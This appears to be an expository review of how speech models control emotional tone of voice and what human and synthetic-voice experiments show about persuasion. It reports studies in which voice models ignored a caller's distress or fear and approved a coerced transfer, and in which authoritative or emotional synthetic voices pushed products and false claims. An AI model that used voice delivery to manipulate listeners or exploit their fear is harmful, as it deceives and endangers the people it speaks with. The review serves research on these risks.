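# Affective voice control and persuasion in frontier speech models

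## What affective voice control is and how speech models do it

The *content* of a message is its words, as a transcript would record them, and its *delivery* is how the speaker says them. A person can say "everything is fine" in a relaxed voice or while crying. The transcript is the same, but a friend on the phone would probably hang up after the relaxed version and stay on the line after the tearful one. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) uses this example and makes nearly the same distinction, between a lexical and a non-lexical channel.

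Affective voice control is the ability of a speech model (an AI system that produces spoken audio) to set the emotion and manner of its voice, on instruction or in response to the listener. Synthetic voices used to be monotonous, but current ones can whisper, laugh, hesitate or sound frightened, and developers get these effects by asking for them in plain English. This gives speech models a possible means of influence that text chatbots lack. It is not obvious how much it adds to their power to change people's minds or get them to act.

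Vocal delivery has several parts, and experiments often vary only one. Prosody is the pitch, loudness, pace, pauses and intonation of speech. Vocal emotion is the feeling a listener hears in the voice, such as fear or warmth. Much of it comes from prosody, and some of the rest comes from sobs, gasps and laughter. Vocal identity is what makes a voice sound like a particular person or kind of person, such as a man in his fifties from Minnesota. Voice cloning uses a recording of a specific person to generate speech that imitates their voice. A paralinguistic cue is anything a listener hears in a voice beyond the words.

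A voice's identity and its manner of speaking can vary independently. A person can whisper or shout and still be recognizable, and two strangers can sound equally afraid. A clone of a daughter's voice might therefore persuade her parent through identity alone, even with rather flat prosody, while an unfamiliar voice would have to persuade through its manner.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

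Persuasion is a change in someone's belief, attitude or intention caused by a message. Compliance is doing what a speaker asks, whether or not one's beliefs have changed. A man who reads out a security code to a caller claiming to be from his bank, while half suspecting fraud, has complied without being persuaded of much. A voter can also be persuaded by the case for a new tax and then do nothing about it. Persuasion and compliance should be treated as separate effects, rather than as degrees of the same one, because delivery might plausibly affect one and not the other. An urgent voice, for example, can hurry people into an action without giving them any reason to believe anything.

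Harmful manipulation is narrower than either. It is influence that exploits emotional or cognitive weaknesses to lead people into harmful choices. One example is voice phishing, or "vishing", which is fraud by phone call or voice message. A moving appeal for a real charity doesn't count, even if the speaker sounds tearful. Emotional reliance is a separate concern. It is an unhealthy dependence on, or attachment to, an AI system, and it can grow over months of pleasant conversation without any message intended to change the user's mind.

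AI laboratories look for some of these abilities with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, not how often it does so in ordinary use. For persuasion, evaluators might have the model argue with volunteers and measure how far the volunteers' opinions move. Laboratories publish the results of their safety tests in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. When the model speaks, evaluators can judge its answer only by the written words, which is called transcript scoring. This is cheap and lets them reuse tests built for text, but it would give the two recordings of "everything is fine" the same mark.

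### From a chain of models to a single one

The first version of ChatGPT's voice feature was what engineers call a cascade. As OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains, it chained together three models:

1. A speech recognition model transcribed what the user said.
2. A language model read the transcript and wrote a reply.
3. A text-to-speech model read the reply aloud.

The user's tone disappears at step 1. Everything after that works from text, which is why Bartelds and colleagues note that a cascaded system cannot act on the caller's voice "by construction". (An engineer could bolt on a separate emotion detector and pass its label along with the transcript, but then the label is all that gets through.)

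A cascade has no way of telling whether the user is sobbing, but its output can still be very expressive. The developer can set the tone at step 3 by picking a voice from a list, supplying a reference recording for the text-to-speech model to imitate, or writing an instruction about style. The language model at step 2 can also mark up its own text. Bartelds and colleagues built their simulated callers this way. GPT-5.5 wrote each line and added emotion tags, and a text-to-speech system from ElevenLabs turned the tagged text into crying, frightened or sarcastic speech.

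A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio directly, without passing everything through text. In a common design, an encoder compresses the incoming sound into a sequence of numerical codes, the model predicts the codes that should come next, and a decoder turns those into a waveform. Because the codes represent sound, the model determines the pitch and pace of a phrase along with its words. The developer can still choose the voice and write instructions for how it should speak. The model now also receives the user's tone of voice, which can, at least in principle, influence how it answers.

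ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode was a model of this kind, but it took turns. It waited for silence before replying, so it could mistake a pause to think or background noise for the end of the user's turn.

GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT on July 8, 2026, can listen and speak at the same time instead of taking turns. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* describes it as "full-duplex", a telecom term for simultaneous transmission and reception. Many times per second, the model chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call on a tool. Delivery therefore also includes timing and how a person uses their voice while someone else is talking, such as the "mm-hmm" of an attentive listener, which is called a backchannel. One sample prompt in OpenAI's developer guide, *Prompting GPT-Live*, sets up an encouraging coach who makes roughly eight to twelve such sounds over half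 a minute of the caller's story, with extra warmth when the caller notices an improvement.

The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) tried a preview version of the model and found that it kept interrupting to laugh at remarks that were not jokes. Willison found this "rude and condescending", though the words alone would have looked harmless in a transcript. After Willison reported the problem to OpenAI, it seemed to happen less.

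GPT-Live also brings back some of the old division of labour. For web searches and harder reasoning, it passes the question to a text model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and speaks the result. So the argument in a spoken answer may come from one model and the tone of voice from another.

### What users and developers can set

ChatGPT users have fairly coarse control over how it speaks. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* lists nine standard voices with short descriptions, such as Cove ("Composed and direct") and Spruce ("Calm and affirming"), plus others for particular languages. Users can ask aloud for a different tone, pace or style during a conversation, but they cannot set an exact speed, and ChatGPT's preset personalities don't apply to the Live voice. That voice now runs on GPT-Live-1.1 and a smaller model, GPT-Live-1.1 Quip. LLM Reference's *GPT-Live Models by OpenAI* (2026) dates both to October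 2026.

Developers get much more control. OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 to them on September 10, 2026 through its API, which lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), developers shape an agent's tone, pace and conversational style through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. The voice layer costs $0.05 a minute, or $3 an hour, and works over ordinary phone lines.

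OpenAI advises developers to make two separate choices. First comes the voice itself, which can be a built-in voice, a custom voice made from a recording (developers have to apply for this), or a new voice that the system designs from a written description of age, accent, pitch and texture. Then come the instructions about how that voice should behave. The guide's samples range quite widely:

- a tutor who listens almost in silence and keeps every "mm-hm" neutral about whether the answer is right;
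- a speaker who talks at about half the usual speed by lengthening the syllables, with no added silences;
- a friend whose "involuntary giggle" builds into a helpless laugh over the caller's story;
- a horror performer who plays a frightened human in a thin, quivering falsetto and the monster in a low whisper.

None of these is a persuasion prompt. But a developer who can prompt a model to use a quivering falsetto for a ghost story can presumably get the same voice for a phone call about a kidnapped relative, unless a safeguard prevents it, because the two requests differ little technically.

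Some instructions concern only delivery. OpenAI's advice for its earlier realtime voice models includes a sample prompt that tells the model not to change the content and to "only increase speaking speed for the same response". An experimenter studying the effects of delivery would want roughly this manipulation.

Google's voice models also offer this kind of control. By November 2025, users could change the speed, tone and accent of Gemini Live, the voice mode of Google's Gemini assistant, as Android Authority's *Gemini Live's native audio model helps it speak more like a human* (2025) reported. The newest model, Gemini 4 Live, arrived on December 2, 2026. *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) announced more than 2,000 voices with it. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live* (McNeal, 2026) describes these as presets for developers, who also get custom voice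 replication. The model produces its first audio in 0.39 seconds, less than a third of the time its September predecessor took. This speed matters for delivery because a long pause before each answer reveals that the speaker is a machine, or at least makes it sound evasive.

The fourth way to set a model's tone of voice is to have it react to the user, and Google sells this too. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API*, which documents an older model, describes a feature called Affective Dialog that lets the model "understand and respond appropriately to users' emotional expressions". OpenAI's starter template for GPT-Live includes a simpler instruction to acknowledge a user's frustration briefly and move on to the next helpful step. Live translation is a special case because the model should match the speaker's own tone. The system in Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* carries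 the original intonation, pacing and pitch over into the other language.

### How exact the control is

Product pages show what a developer can ask for, but not whether the voice changes as requested. Rabin, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) measured one small part of this in *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?*. They gave the same 105-word script to 22 synthetic voices, 11 from Google and 11 from OpenAI, with instructions to read it in either a polite and formal style or a casual and informal one. Neither instruction mentioned speed. Each voice read the script ten times in each style, for a total of 440 recordings.

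All 11 Google voices slowed down when the instruction asked for politeness, as human speakers tend to do. So did 8 of the 11 OpenAI voices. The other three also slowed down, but not by a statistically significant amount. The Google voice Charon took about 48 seconds for the polite version and 33 for the casual one, a big difference given that the instructions changed by only an adverb or two and didn't directly ask for a change in speed. A developer who requests a social manner gets a set of acoustic changes that the model has learned from human speech.

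Rabin and colleagues report such differences as standard deviation (SD) effects, as does most persuasion research. An SD effect is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results scatter around their average. Cohen's *d* is the usual version. Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25 points, and a speech raises the average rating by 5 points. The effect is 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2 SD. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average listener now rates the policy higher than about 58% of people did before the speech.

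The same calculation for Charon gives an effect of 4.24 SD, which would be absurdly large for a change of opinion. The effect is so large because the standard deviation is small. One synthetic voice reading one script varies by only a few seconds from take to take, whereas people's opinions on a policy vary enormously. SD effects let researchers compare studies that use different scales, but a 4 SD change in how a voice sounds doesn't imply anything close to a 4 SD change in what its listeners think.

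Changing one feature of prosody while leaving the others alone is harder than changing the whole manner of speaking. Li, Nayak and Coler (2026), in *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?*, tried it with Qwen3-TTS, a publicly released text-to-speech model from Alibaba. They took 24 short English sentences that could be sincere or sarcastic, kept a single synthetic speaker, and crossed three features: pitch variation (lively or flat), loudness (loud or soft) and duration (fast or slow). This gave eight versions of each sentence, or 192 clips. They again controlled the voice with plain English prompts. For the slow, flat and soft version, they asked for a "very slow, dragging tempo" and a quiet voice, almost a mumble.

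The instructions alone had only a small effect on pitch variation. Li and colleagues generated 100 samples of each version of every sentence. Pitch varied by about 40 Hz in the "lively" samples and 35 Hz in the "flat" ones, a difference of only about 0.3 SD given the spread of around 16 Hz within each group. The researchers then selected the samples that differed most on the intended feature and least on the other two. In these clips, the intended differences were 1.14 SD for pitch variation, 0.81 for loudness and 1.76 for duration, while the unintended ones stayed below 0.25.

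So precise control of prosody is possible, but here it came from prompting *plus* selection. Someone preparing a recorded message can afford to generate a hundred takes and keep the best. A model in a live conversation has to go with something close to its first attempt. (Qwen3-TTS is also a fairly small open model, and the big commercial ones may well follow such instructions more closely.)

Sixty-six listeners then rated the clips for sarcasm on a five-point scale, each hearing all 24 sentences once, with three in each version. Only loudness had a clear effect, with loud versions scoring about 0.3 points higher than soft ones. The effects of pitch variation and pace were too small to distinguish from chance. The listeners heard no context, many of them were not native speakers, and any two of them agreed rather poorly, though the averages were stable. This is thin evidence about sarcasm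 in real conversation, but it does show that changing one acoustic feature, with the same words and speaker, can shift what listeners take a sentence to mean.

Li and colleagues also played the clips to Qwen3-Omni, an AI model that accepts audio, and asked it for the same ratings. Its scores depended mainly on pace and hardly at all on loudness, and it rated slow speech as more sarcastic. Its scores didn't correlate significantly with the human scores. This is only one model and one kind of judgment, but it's a reason to be careful about replacing human listeners with AI when judging tone of voice.

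### Detecting emotion without acting on it

Affective voice control includes both producing a tone on request and responding to the user's tone. Speech models seem to be much weaker at the second. Bartelds and colleagues tested four commercial speech-to-speech systems. Two came from Alibaba (Qwen3.5 Omni Plus and Qwen3.5 Omni Flash), one from Google (Gemini 3.1 Flash Live) and one from OpenAI (GPT Realtime 2). Each system played an official in a phone call where the caller's words and voice suggested different actions.

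In the first scenario, an emergency dispatcher calls back someone who insists that nothing is wrong while crying. In the second, a bank officer confirms a transfer of $8,400 that the customer authorizes in a frightened voice. In the third, a recruiter for a food drive hears a plainly sarcastic "yes". Bartelds and colleagues ran each scenario ten times per system, five with the crying, frightened or sarcastic voice and five with a calm or sincere one. All five human listeners who checked the clips beforehand heard the intended emotion every time.

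The systems acted on the speakers' words rather than their tone of voice. In every run, all four closed the crying caller's call and enrolled the sarcastic volunteer. They approved the frightened customer's transfer in 19 of 20 runs, and the exception came from OpenAI's model.

Three of the four systems could detect the emotion, but this didn't carry over into their decisions. When Bartelds and colleagues played the same opening clips and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus reliably said yes, and said it less often for the neutral versions. A text model that saw only the written words almost never did, so the answers must have come from the sound. The exception, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, labelled the calm customer frightened as often as the frightened one, and labelled the neutral version sarcastic more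 often than the sarcastic one. Google's *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* advertises that model's improved recognition of pitch and pace, which may be true.

Models did worse at identifying traits of the speaker, such as age and accent. When elderly-sounding voices read lines written for a small child, GPT Realtime 2 estimated the speaker's age at around five. When an Australian voice read a passage about Italy, the same model reported an Italian accent and cited features that were not in the audio. Bartelds and colleagues mention two explanations from earlier research, and both could be right. Many speech models were developed from text models and may still rely more on words than on sound, and the part of the model that encodes sound may lose vocal detail in its deeper layers.

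Explicitly ordering the systems not to act on the wording alone when the voice signalled distress or coercion helped in one scenario. When the customer sounded frightened, Gemini now escalated the transfer every time. OpenAI's model and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus each did so in four runs out of five, and Qwen3.5 Omni Flash did so in only two. Every system still approved the calm request in four of five runs, so the order did not simply make them cautious about all transfers. But the systems acting as dispatchers still closed the call on the crying caller in 19 of 20 runs, although they now often mentioned the caller's distress first.

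For persuasion, this result is mildly reassuring. A human con artist listens for hesitation and adjusts, but by default these systems mostly didn't adjust their decisions to anything in the voice. However, each condition was run only five times, and all four systems are older than GPT-Live-1 and Gemini 4 Live. The wire-fraud result also suggests that a developer who wants a system to exploit fear in a caller's voice could partly achieve this with a better prompt. Bartelds and colleagues scored only what each system decided, so a system that approved the frightened customer's transfer may also have spoken in a soothing voice.

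## Experiments with human speakers

Psychologists have studied how a speaker's voice affects persuasion since at least the 1960s, mostly with people reading the words. Usually, two groups hear the same script, each in a different delivery, and then rate the product or policy it recommends. If the researchers assigned listeners to the groups at random, any difference in ratings beyond chance comes from the delivery.

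For a long time, experiments on voice and persuasion gave conflicting results. For example, *Vocal Speed and Processing of Persuasive Messages* (Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) lists studies where fast talkers were more persuasive, less persuasive, or no different from slow ones. Many recent experiments use one theory to explain the conflict, and they focus on how confident the voice sounds.

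### The elaboration likelihood model

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model in the 1980s. "Elaboration" is their word for careful thought about the content of a message. How much a listener elaborates depends on motivation (whether the proposal affects them) and ability (whether they can follow it and have time to think). Someone half-listening to a radio advert in traffic elaborates very little, while a student listening to a plan to raise their own tuition fees probably elaborates a lot.

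The model's central claim is that the same feature of a speaker can influence people by different mechanisms, depending on how hard they are thinking. Guyer, Briñol and colleagues (2021), in *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence*, apply this to a confident voice:

- When listeners think little, the voice is a shortcut, or "peripheral cue". The speaker sounds sure, so the claim is probably right.
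- When listeners think hard, the voice colours their thoughts. They do go through the arguments, but they interpret the ambiguous ones more favourably.
- In between, when nothing pushes listeners towards either extreme, the voice affects how much they think. A confident speaker seems worth the effort. Closer attention then helps a strong argument and exposes a weak one.

If this is right, sounding more confident can make a bad case *less* persuasive.

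Listeners who think hard may also treat the voice as evidence. In one experiment that Guyer and colleagues review, a confident voice improved attitudes to a public speaking course but not to a photography course, presumably because it suggested that the public speaking course worked. In another, students read a case for or against compulsory final exams and wrote down their thoughts, then heard the same passage in a confident or an unconfident voice. The confident voice made attitudes more favourable among those who had read the case for exams and less favourable among those who had read the case against, apparently because it made them surer of thoughts they already had.

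The mechanism matters because, in persuasion research generally, attitudes based on careful thought last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better than those based on a shortcut. For voices this was still an assumption in 2021, when Guyer and colleagues knew of no study that had tested how durable attitudes were after a confident or an unconfident delivery.

### Speed, intonation and pitch

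*Speech Rate, Intonation, and Pitch* (Guyer, Fabrigar and Vaughan-Johnston, 2019) reports three experiments that tested two of these mechanisms, the shortcut and the colouring of thoughts. The first divided 394 people among eight conditions, which combined high or low levels of thought, fast or slow speech, and falling or rising intonation (the movement of pitch at the end of a sentence). English speakers usually lower their pitch at the end of a statement and raise it for a yes-or-no question, so a statement that ends on a rise can sound unsure. Fast speech and falling intonation each made the speaker seem more confident.

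In the other two experiments, with 412 and 397 people, the researchers digitally raised or lowered the pitch of the whole voice. To encourage hard thinking, they gave people a quiet, semi-private space and a sense of personal responsibility. To discourage it, they had people remember an eight-digit number while listening and told them that nobody was likely to read their answers. The lower voice sounded more confident under both conditions, and it was more persuasive.

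The two groups seemed to form their attitudes differently. Distracted listeners who found the speaker confident liked the proposal more, but their thoughts about it were no more favourable. Attentive listeners who found the speaker confident did have more favourable thoughts, and these statistically accounted for the link between the speaker's confidence and their attitudes.

This is what the model predicts, though the evidence for the two routes is weaker than the evidence that pitch has an effect. The researchers controlled pitch, but they measured perceived confidence and thoughts without controlling them, and in the pitch experiments they did so after people had stated their attitudes. Someone who has just endorsed a proposal may well remember its advocate as confident. Guyer and colleagues tested alternative explanations in the pitch experiments and found no support for them, which somewhat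 strengthens the evidence for the two routes.

In later work on speed (six studies, with 3,958 people in total), Guyer and colleagues tested a wider range than the 2019 comparison of fast and slow. The first study used four speeds, from 35% below the baseline to 13% above it. Across the studies, as speech got faster, the speaker seemed more confident and listeners engaged more with the arguments, up to a point where these gains levelled off or reversed. The proposed explanation is that very slow speech is boring, while very fast speech is hard to follow and may sound anxious. An experiment that compares only two speeds could therefore find a benefit, a harm or no effect, depending on which two it uses.

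### Speakers who try to persuade

Digital editing isolates one feature of a voice, but people who want to persuade may not use that feature, or may change several others at the same time. In *How the Voice Persuades*, Van Zant and Berger (2019) instead let speakers choose their own vocal tactics. They asked 24 people to read a favourable review of a smart TV aloud twice, once normally and once trying to persuade a listener to buy it. The speakers could not change the words, and a raffle for a $50 gift card rewarded success. Then 713 online workers each heard one recording and rated the TV on a seven-point scale.

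The persuasive readings raised the average rating from 5.01 to 5.17, an effect of 0.15 SD. This is small and only just distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.29). Half the listeners had also seen a notice that the manufacturer had paid for the review. The notice lowered ratings by 0.16 SD, about as much as the amateur speakers raised them by reading persuasively. It did not appreciably weaken the effect of the voice.

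A second experiment, with 1,104 listeners, made the persuasive intent harder to miss. In some scripts the speaker said outright that they wanted to convince the listener to buy the TV. This cost them 0.32 SD, but the persuasive delivery still added 0.18 SD, with or without the announcement. (On the single question of whether listeners would like to buy the TV, the gain was only 0.11 SD and not statistically significant.)

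In the third experiment, 45 speakers wrote their own short reviews of a task that involved guessing emotions from photographs of faces, some with instructions to write persuasively. Among 1,086 listeners, persuasive writing made no detectable difference, while persuasive delivery had an effect of 0.28 SD. This is weak evidence that delivery matters more than content, because the speakers had only three to six sentences in which to praise a laboratory task, which gave them little to work with. Expert writers with a more substantial topic would probably have done better.

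Listeners noticed the speakers' attempts to persuade them. They rated how obviously the speaker was trying to persuade them, giving an average of 4.56 out of 7 for the persuasive readings and 4.18 for the normal ones. This result counts against a possibility Van Zant and Berger had considered, that vocal persuasion works because listeners don't detect it.

The last experiment measured a choice instead of an opinion. Its 1,313 listeners could spend the rest of the study on the task the speaker recommended or on a similar one with photographs of body postures. The share who picked the recommended task was 76% after a normal reading and 81% after a persuasive one. Of these experiments, this one came closest to measuring compliance, although the listeners gave up nothing by going along with the speaker. It also used recordings from only two speakers, whom the researchers had selected because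 their loudness changed by a typical amount and their other vocal features changed little. Van Zant and Berger acknowledge that they may have picked unusually effective speakers.

#### Which cues worked

Van Zant and Berger used software to measure the 188 recordings from the first three experiments. When people tried to persuade, they spoke louder, varied their loudness more, raised their pitch and talked a little faster. Only loudness and its variation predicted listeners' attitudes, not pitch, speed, pauses or intonation at the end of the recording. A new group of 44 speakers wore clip-on microphones, so that leaning towards the computer could not make them seem louder. They again raised their volume, pitch and the variation in both, but they didn't speed up.

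Still, average loudness is unlikely to explain most of the effect. In the clip-on recordings, the persuasive readings were one decibel louder, which is close to the smallest change most people can hear. When Van Zant and Berger adjusted for both loudness measures, the standardized effect of persuasive delivery on attitudes fell only from 0.10 to 0.09. Most of the effect must have come through something that the software measured badly or not at all. They suggest emphasis as one possibility. People raise their volume on the words they care about, and this would mostly not show up in a summary of the whole recording.

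Lower pitch was more persuasive in the 2019 experiments by Guyer and colleagues. Van Zant and Berger's speakers raised their pitch when they tried to persuade, and it made no difference, but they raised it by less than one semitone, which may be too little to matter. The topic could matter too. Van Zant and Berger suggest that a listener deciding on a matter of taste wants to know how much the speaker likes the thing, which loudness conveys well. Where accuracy is important, listeners may care more about signs of competence, such as faster speech or falling intonation.

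#### From confidence to sincerity

The proposed explanation is that persuasive delivery changes what listeners infer about the speaker's own opinion. In the choice experiment, it raised perceived confidence by 0.49 SD. Listeners who thought the speaker sounded more confident also thought the speaker liked the task more, and this belief predicted their choice. Persuasive delivery also made speakers seem more likable (0.56 SD) and more knowledgeable (0.39 SD), but neither impression predicted the choice when the analysis included the other impressions. Listeners who found the speaker pushy were less likely to choose the recommended task.

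Perceived sincerity also rose, by 0.43 SD, even though listeners could tell that the speaker was trying to persuade them. Van Zant and Berger argue that people see tone of voice as spontaneous and hard to control, so listeners take a confident tone as a sign of real enthusiasm rather than a sales tactic.

That inference is reasonable for a human speaker but much less reasonable for a speech model, which can produce a confident tone on instruction without holding any opinion of the TV. Listeners who know this should discount the tone, but they may not, and only experiments with synthetic voices can show whether they do.

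### When confidence helps a strong case and not a weak one

In *Falling Vocal Intonation Signals Speaker Confidence and Conditionally Boosts Persuasion*, Vaughan-Johnston et al. (2024) tested persuasion when listeners gave the message a moderate amount of thought. Listeners heard an argument for a junk food tax or, in the second of three experiments, for letting students pay tuition by working for their university. Each argument had a strong and a weak version. The strong version of the tax argument said the tax would fund a number of healthy lifestyle programmes and cited an Oxford professor. The weak version said it would "partially fund programs for a small number of citizens" and cited sources such as an unnamed college student.

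To keep the level of thought moderate, the researchers avoided distractions and left it unclear whether the proposal would affect the listener. The 277 Spanish students in the first experiment learned only that some provinces were considering the tax.

In the first experiment, Vaughan-Johnston et al. shifted the pitch of the last word in 12 of the 22 sentences up or down by 35 Hz, and left the other 96% of the words unchanged. This small change raised perceived confidence from 4.82 with rising intonation to 5.55 with falling intonation, on a seven-point scale. But intonation had no overall effect on attitudes to the tax, because its effect depended on the arguments. The table shows how much attitudes changed, on a seven-point scale, when intonation fell instead of rising.

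| Experiment | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 1: 277 students in Spain, about half of sentences edited | +0.38 (p = 0.07) | −0.24 (p = 0.29) |
| 2: 321 students in Canada, about half of sentences edited | +0.38 (p = 0.04) | −0.47 (p = 0.01) |
| 3: UK online workers, 75% of sentences edited | +0.40 (p = 0.09) | −0.36 (p = 0.13) |
| 3: UK online workers, 25% of sentences edited | +0.19 (p = 0.49) | +0.47 (p = 0.06) |

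The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if intonation had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Only the two results from the second experiment meet that threshold. However, the hypothesis concerns the contrast between the columns. That contrast was significant in the first two experiments and in the third when 75% of the sentences were edited, but not when 25% were.

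Falling intonation increased persuasion when the arguments were strong, the listeners were moderately engaged, and the intonation occurred in about half of the sentences or more. Under those conditions, the gain was about 0.4 points, or roughly 0.3 SD. With weak arguments, it had no reliable effect or reduced persuasion. The second experiment also gave more direct evidence that people were thinking harder. After falling intonation, about 76% of listeners' thoughts were relevant to the message, compared with 67% after rising intonation, and their thoughts matched their attitudes more closely.

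This evidence is fairly fragile. The researchers did not preregister any of the experiments, and several of the important p-values are close to the threshold. They also had an unpublished study in which the contrast was not significant, although the pooled result stayed significant when they included it. Guyer (2016), in *Investigating Multiple Roles of Vocal Confidence in Persuasion*, a doctoral thesis, had already tested intonation at a moderate level of thought and found no support for the mechanism. (This may be the same unpublished study.)

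More fundamentally, the elaboration likelihood model is hard to refute with results like these, because under it a confident voice can increase persuasion, reduce it or have no effect, depending on how much people are thinking. Vaughan-Johnston et al. describe their "moderate" level of thought as more of a pragmatic claim than a theoretical one. A sceptic would want researchers to measure the level of thought separately and predict the outcome in advance.

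In the second experiment, the strong case beat the weak one by 1.14 points, while intonation changed attitudes by less than half a point in either direction. This comparison exaggerates the importance of content, because the researchers wrote the weak arguments to be bad, and few persuaders would use them. But the results suggest that, for listeners who are paying some attention, a confident voice works better as an addition to good arguments than as a replacement for them.

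A rising voice does not signal doubt everywhere. Vaughan-Johnston et al. point out that speakers of Australian English may end a statement on a rise to check that the listener has understood. In a conversation, someone who only makes assertions may also seem uninterested in the other person's view.

### Emotion and requests

All of these experiments are about confidence. None varied fear, sadness or warmth, so we can't tell from them whether a frightened caller collects more money than a calm one who says the same words.

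The research on vocal emotion that Guyer and colleagues review concerns an earlier step, whether listeners can recognize the emotion. People reliably recognize anger, sadness, boredom, fear and happiness in a voice, and monolingual Spanish speakers identified emotions in recordings of English, German and Arabic speakers. Recognition tends to be more accurate within a cultural group than across groups. According to the same review, short bursts of emotion reveal feelings in ways that are hard to fake, and people treat vocal expressions as good evidence of what someone feels and intends.

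However, a listener can recognize an emotion without acting on it, as when someone hears that a caller is scared and still hangs up.

In 1986, Oksenberg, Coleman and Cannell studied telephone interviewers who asked strangers to do a long phone interview. According to Van Zant and Berger's summary, interviewers whose pitch varied more seemed more likable and got more people to agree. This was a real request that people could refuse, so the study is more realistic than one that asks people to rate a hypothetical TV. But it compares different interviewers, not different readings by the same person, and the ones with lively voices may have been better at the job in other ways.

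It is also hard to reconcile with the choice experiment, where likability did not independently predict what people chose. Van Zant and Berger suggest that likability matters more when the listener may deal with the speaker again. If so, warmth would matter more in an assistant that someone talks to every day than in a one-off advert. They also suggest that dominance, which put listeners off in their experiment, might work for a speaker with real authority or a credible threat, both of which someone impersonating a police officer on the phone pretends to have.

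### Short recordings, strangers and low stakes

The main strength of these designs is that the words stay the same, apart from occasional slips by the speakers, so scoring transcripts would have missed every effect of the voice.

Across Van Zant and Berger's first three experiments, the average effect on attitudes was 0.21 SD. This isn't an upper limit, because the speakers were untrained volunteers who had only one or two takes and no live listener to react to. Van Zant and Berger also say that speakers may have a lot of untapped potential.

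Other features of the experiments could exaggerate the effect of delivery. The listeners were mainly students and online workers, who heard a stranger talk briefly about something they had little reason to care about and usually had nothing to lose. People with firm opinions or their own money at risk might be harder to persuade. Vaughan-Johnston et al. also suggest that a confident tone may stop working once the speaker turns out to be wrong, but listeners who hear a single recording have no chance to find that out.

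Finally, the researchers measured participants' attitudes within minutes of the recording. An effect that fades by the next morning would do little to change an election, but it would last long enough to help a caller persuade someone to make a bank transfer during the call.

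## Experiments that change only the AI's voice

Synthetic voices allow cleaner experiments than human speakers do. A speech synthesizer can read the same script in a steady voice and a trembling one, and fatigue or boredom won't change its delivery over a thousand phone calls. These experiments can also show whether listeners discount an enthusiastic tone when it comes from a machine.

The strictest experiments give every listener the same words and change only the voice. Others keep the AI's instructions constant but let it talk with each participant, so the words vary from one conversation to the next, partly because people may speak differently to different voices. The outcome measures vary a lot in realism, from ratings on a seven-point scale to clicks on real adverts.

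### Sales pitches and false claims in Mandarin

Designers use the term "dark pattern" for an interface that tricks people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a website that hides its cancel button. In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a voice could do the same. They used a commercial speech engine from the Chinese company Xunfei to generate a female voice in a neutral style, like an ordinary voice assistant's, and in five others: authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent and uncertain. Each of the five had a normal and an exaggerated version. The researchers made only slight changes to the texts to suit the voices.

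Thirty-six people, with an average age of 22.6, listened to the clips on a mock website. In the shopping tasks, the voice recommended products, urged people to buy, or discouraged returns and bad reviews. In the question-answering tasks, it read out statements the researchers had confirmed were false.

The largest effects came from a task where people clicked on one of several options. The product the researchers wanted to promote won 2.9% of choices with the neutral voice, 35.3% with the authoritative voice, and 61.7% with the exaggerated authoritative voice. The share of choices that went to false answers rose from 22.7% to 77.3% with the authoritative voice and from 27.2% to 81.8% with the emotional voice. It rose less with the friendly voice, from 34.8% to 55.9%.

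These effects are much larger than the five-point change in choices that Van Zant and Berger got from human speakers, and they are probably inflated. The paper's headline figure, an increase of 2,027.6%, is the rise from 2.9% to 61.7%. If people had three options, as a diagram in the paper suggests, random clicking would have given the product about a third of the choices, so 2.9% is strangely low for the neutral version. And if the other options stayed in the neutral voice, the promoted one may have won partly because it sounded different from them, rather than because it sounded authoritative.

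In other tasks, people used seven-point scales to rate how much they wanted to buy something or how much they trusted a claim. The effects were much smaller and less consistent.

| Voice | Intention to buy, neutral → altered | Trust in a false claim, neutral → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 3.12 → 3.76 | 4.97 → 5.20 |
| Friendly | 2.88 → 3.23 | 4.91 → 4.42 |
| Urgent | 3.50 → 3.74 | 4.78 → 3.85 |

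The friendly and urgent voices made people more inclined to buy but less willing to believe what they heard. One participant said the friendly voice "felt too casual for the context" of factual information. The urgent voice increased the intention to buy, but a more extreme version lowered it to 3.24, below the score for the neutral reading. One participant said of the urgency that "when it became too intense, I developed a sense of resistance".

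Even the modest gains in the table are uncertain. The neutral readings scored from 2.88 to 3.50 for intention to buy, a gap about as large as the biggest effect of changing the voice (0.64). For that outcome, Zhang and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the neutral, normal and exaggerated versions, though the effect of intensity varied between voices.

It's also hard to say which acoustic features were responsible for the results. The researchers designed the urgent voice to be fast, but they measured its speech rate at 4.4 onsets per second, compared with 4.6 for the neutral voice. The normal friendly voice was supposed to be higher in pitch than the neutral one but was about 23 Hz lower. They started from Xunfei's ready-made styles before adjusting pitch and speed, so listeners may have heard what seemed like a different speaker as well as a different manner.

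In the debriefing, participants named the style of the voice correctly 76.1% of the time, although Zhang and colleagues argue that the manipulation often worked without people consciously detecting it. Participants could hear that a voice sounded authoritative or emotional, but they may have missed how much this affected their choices, which is harder to establish from an interview.

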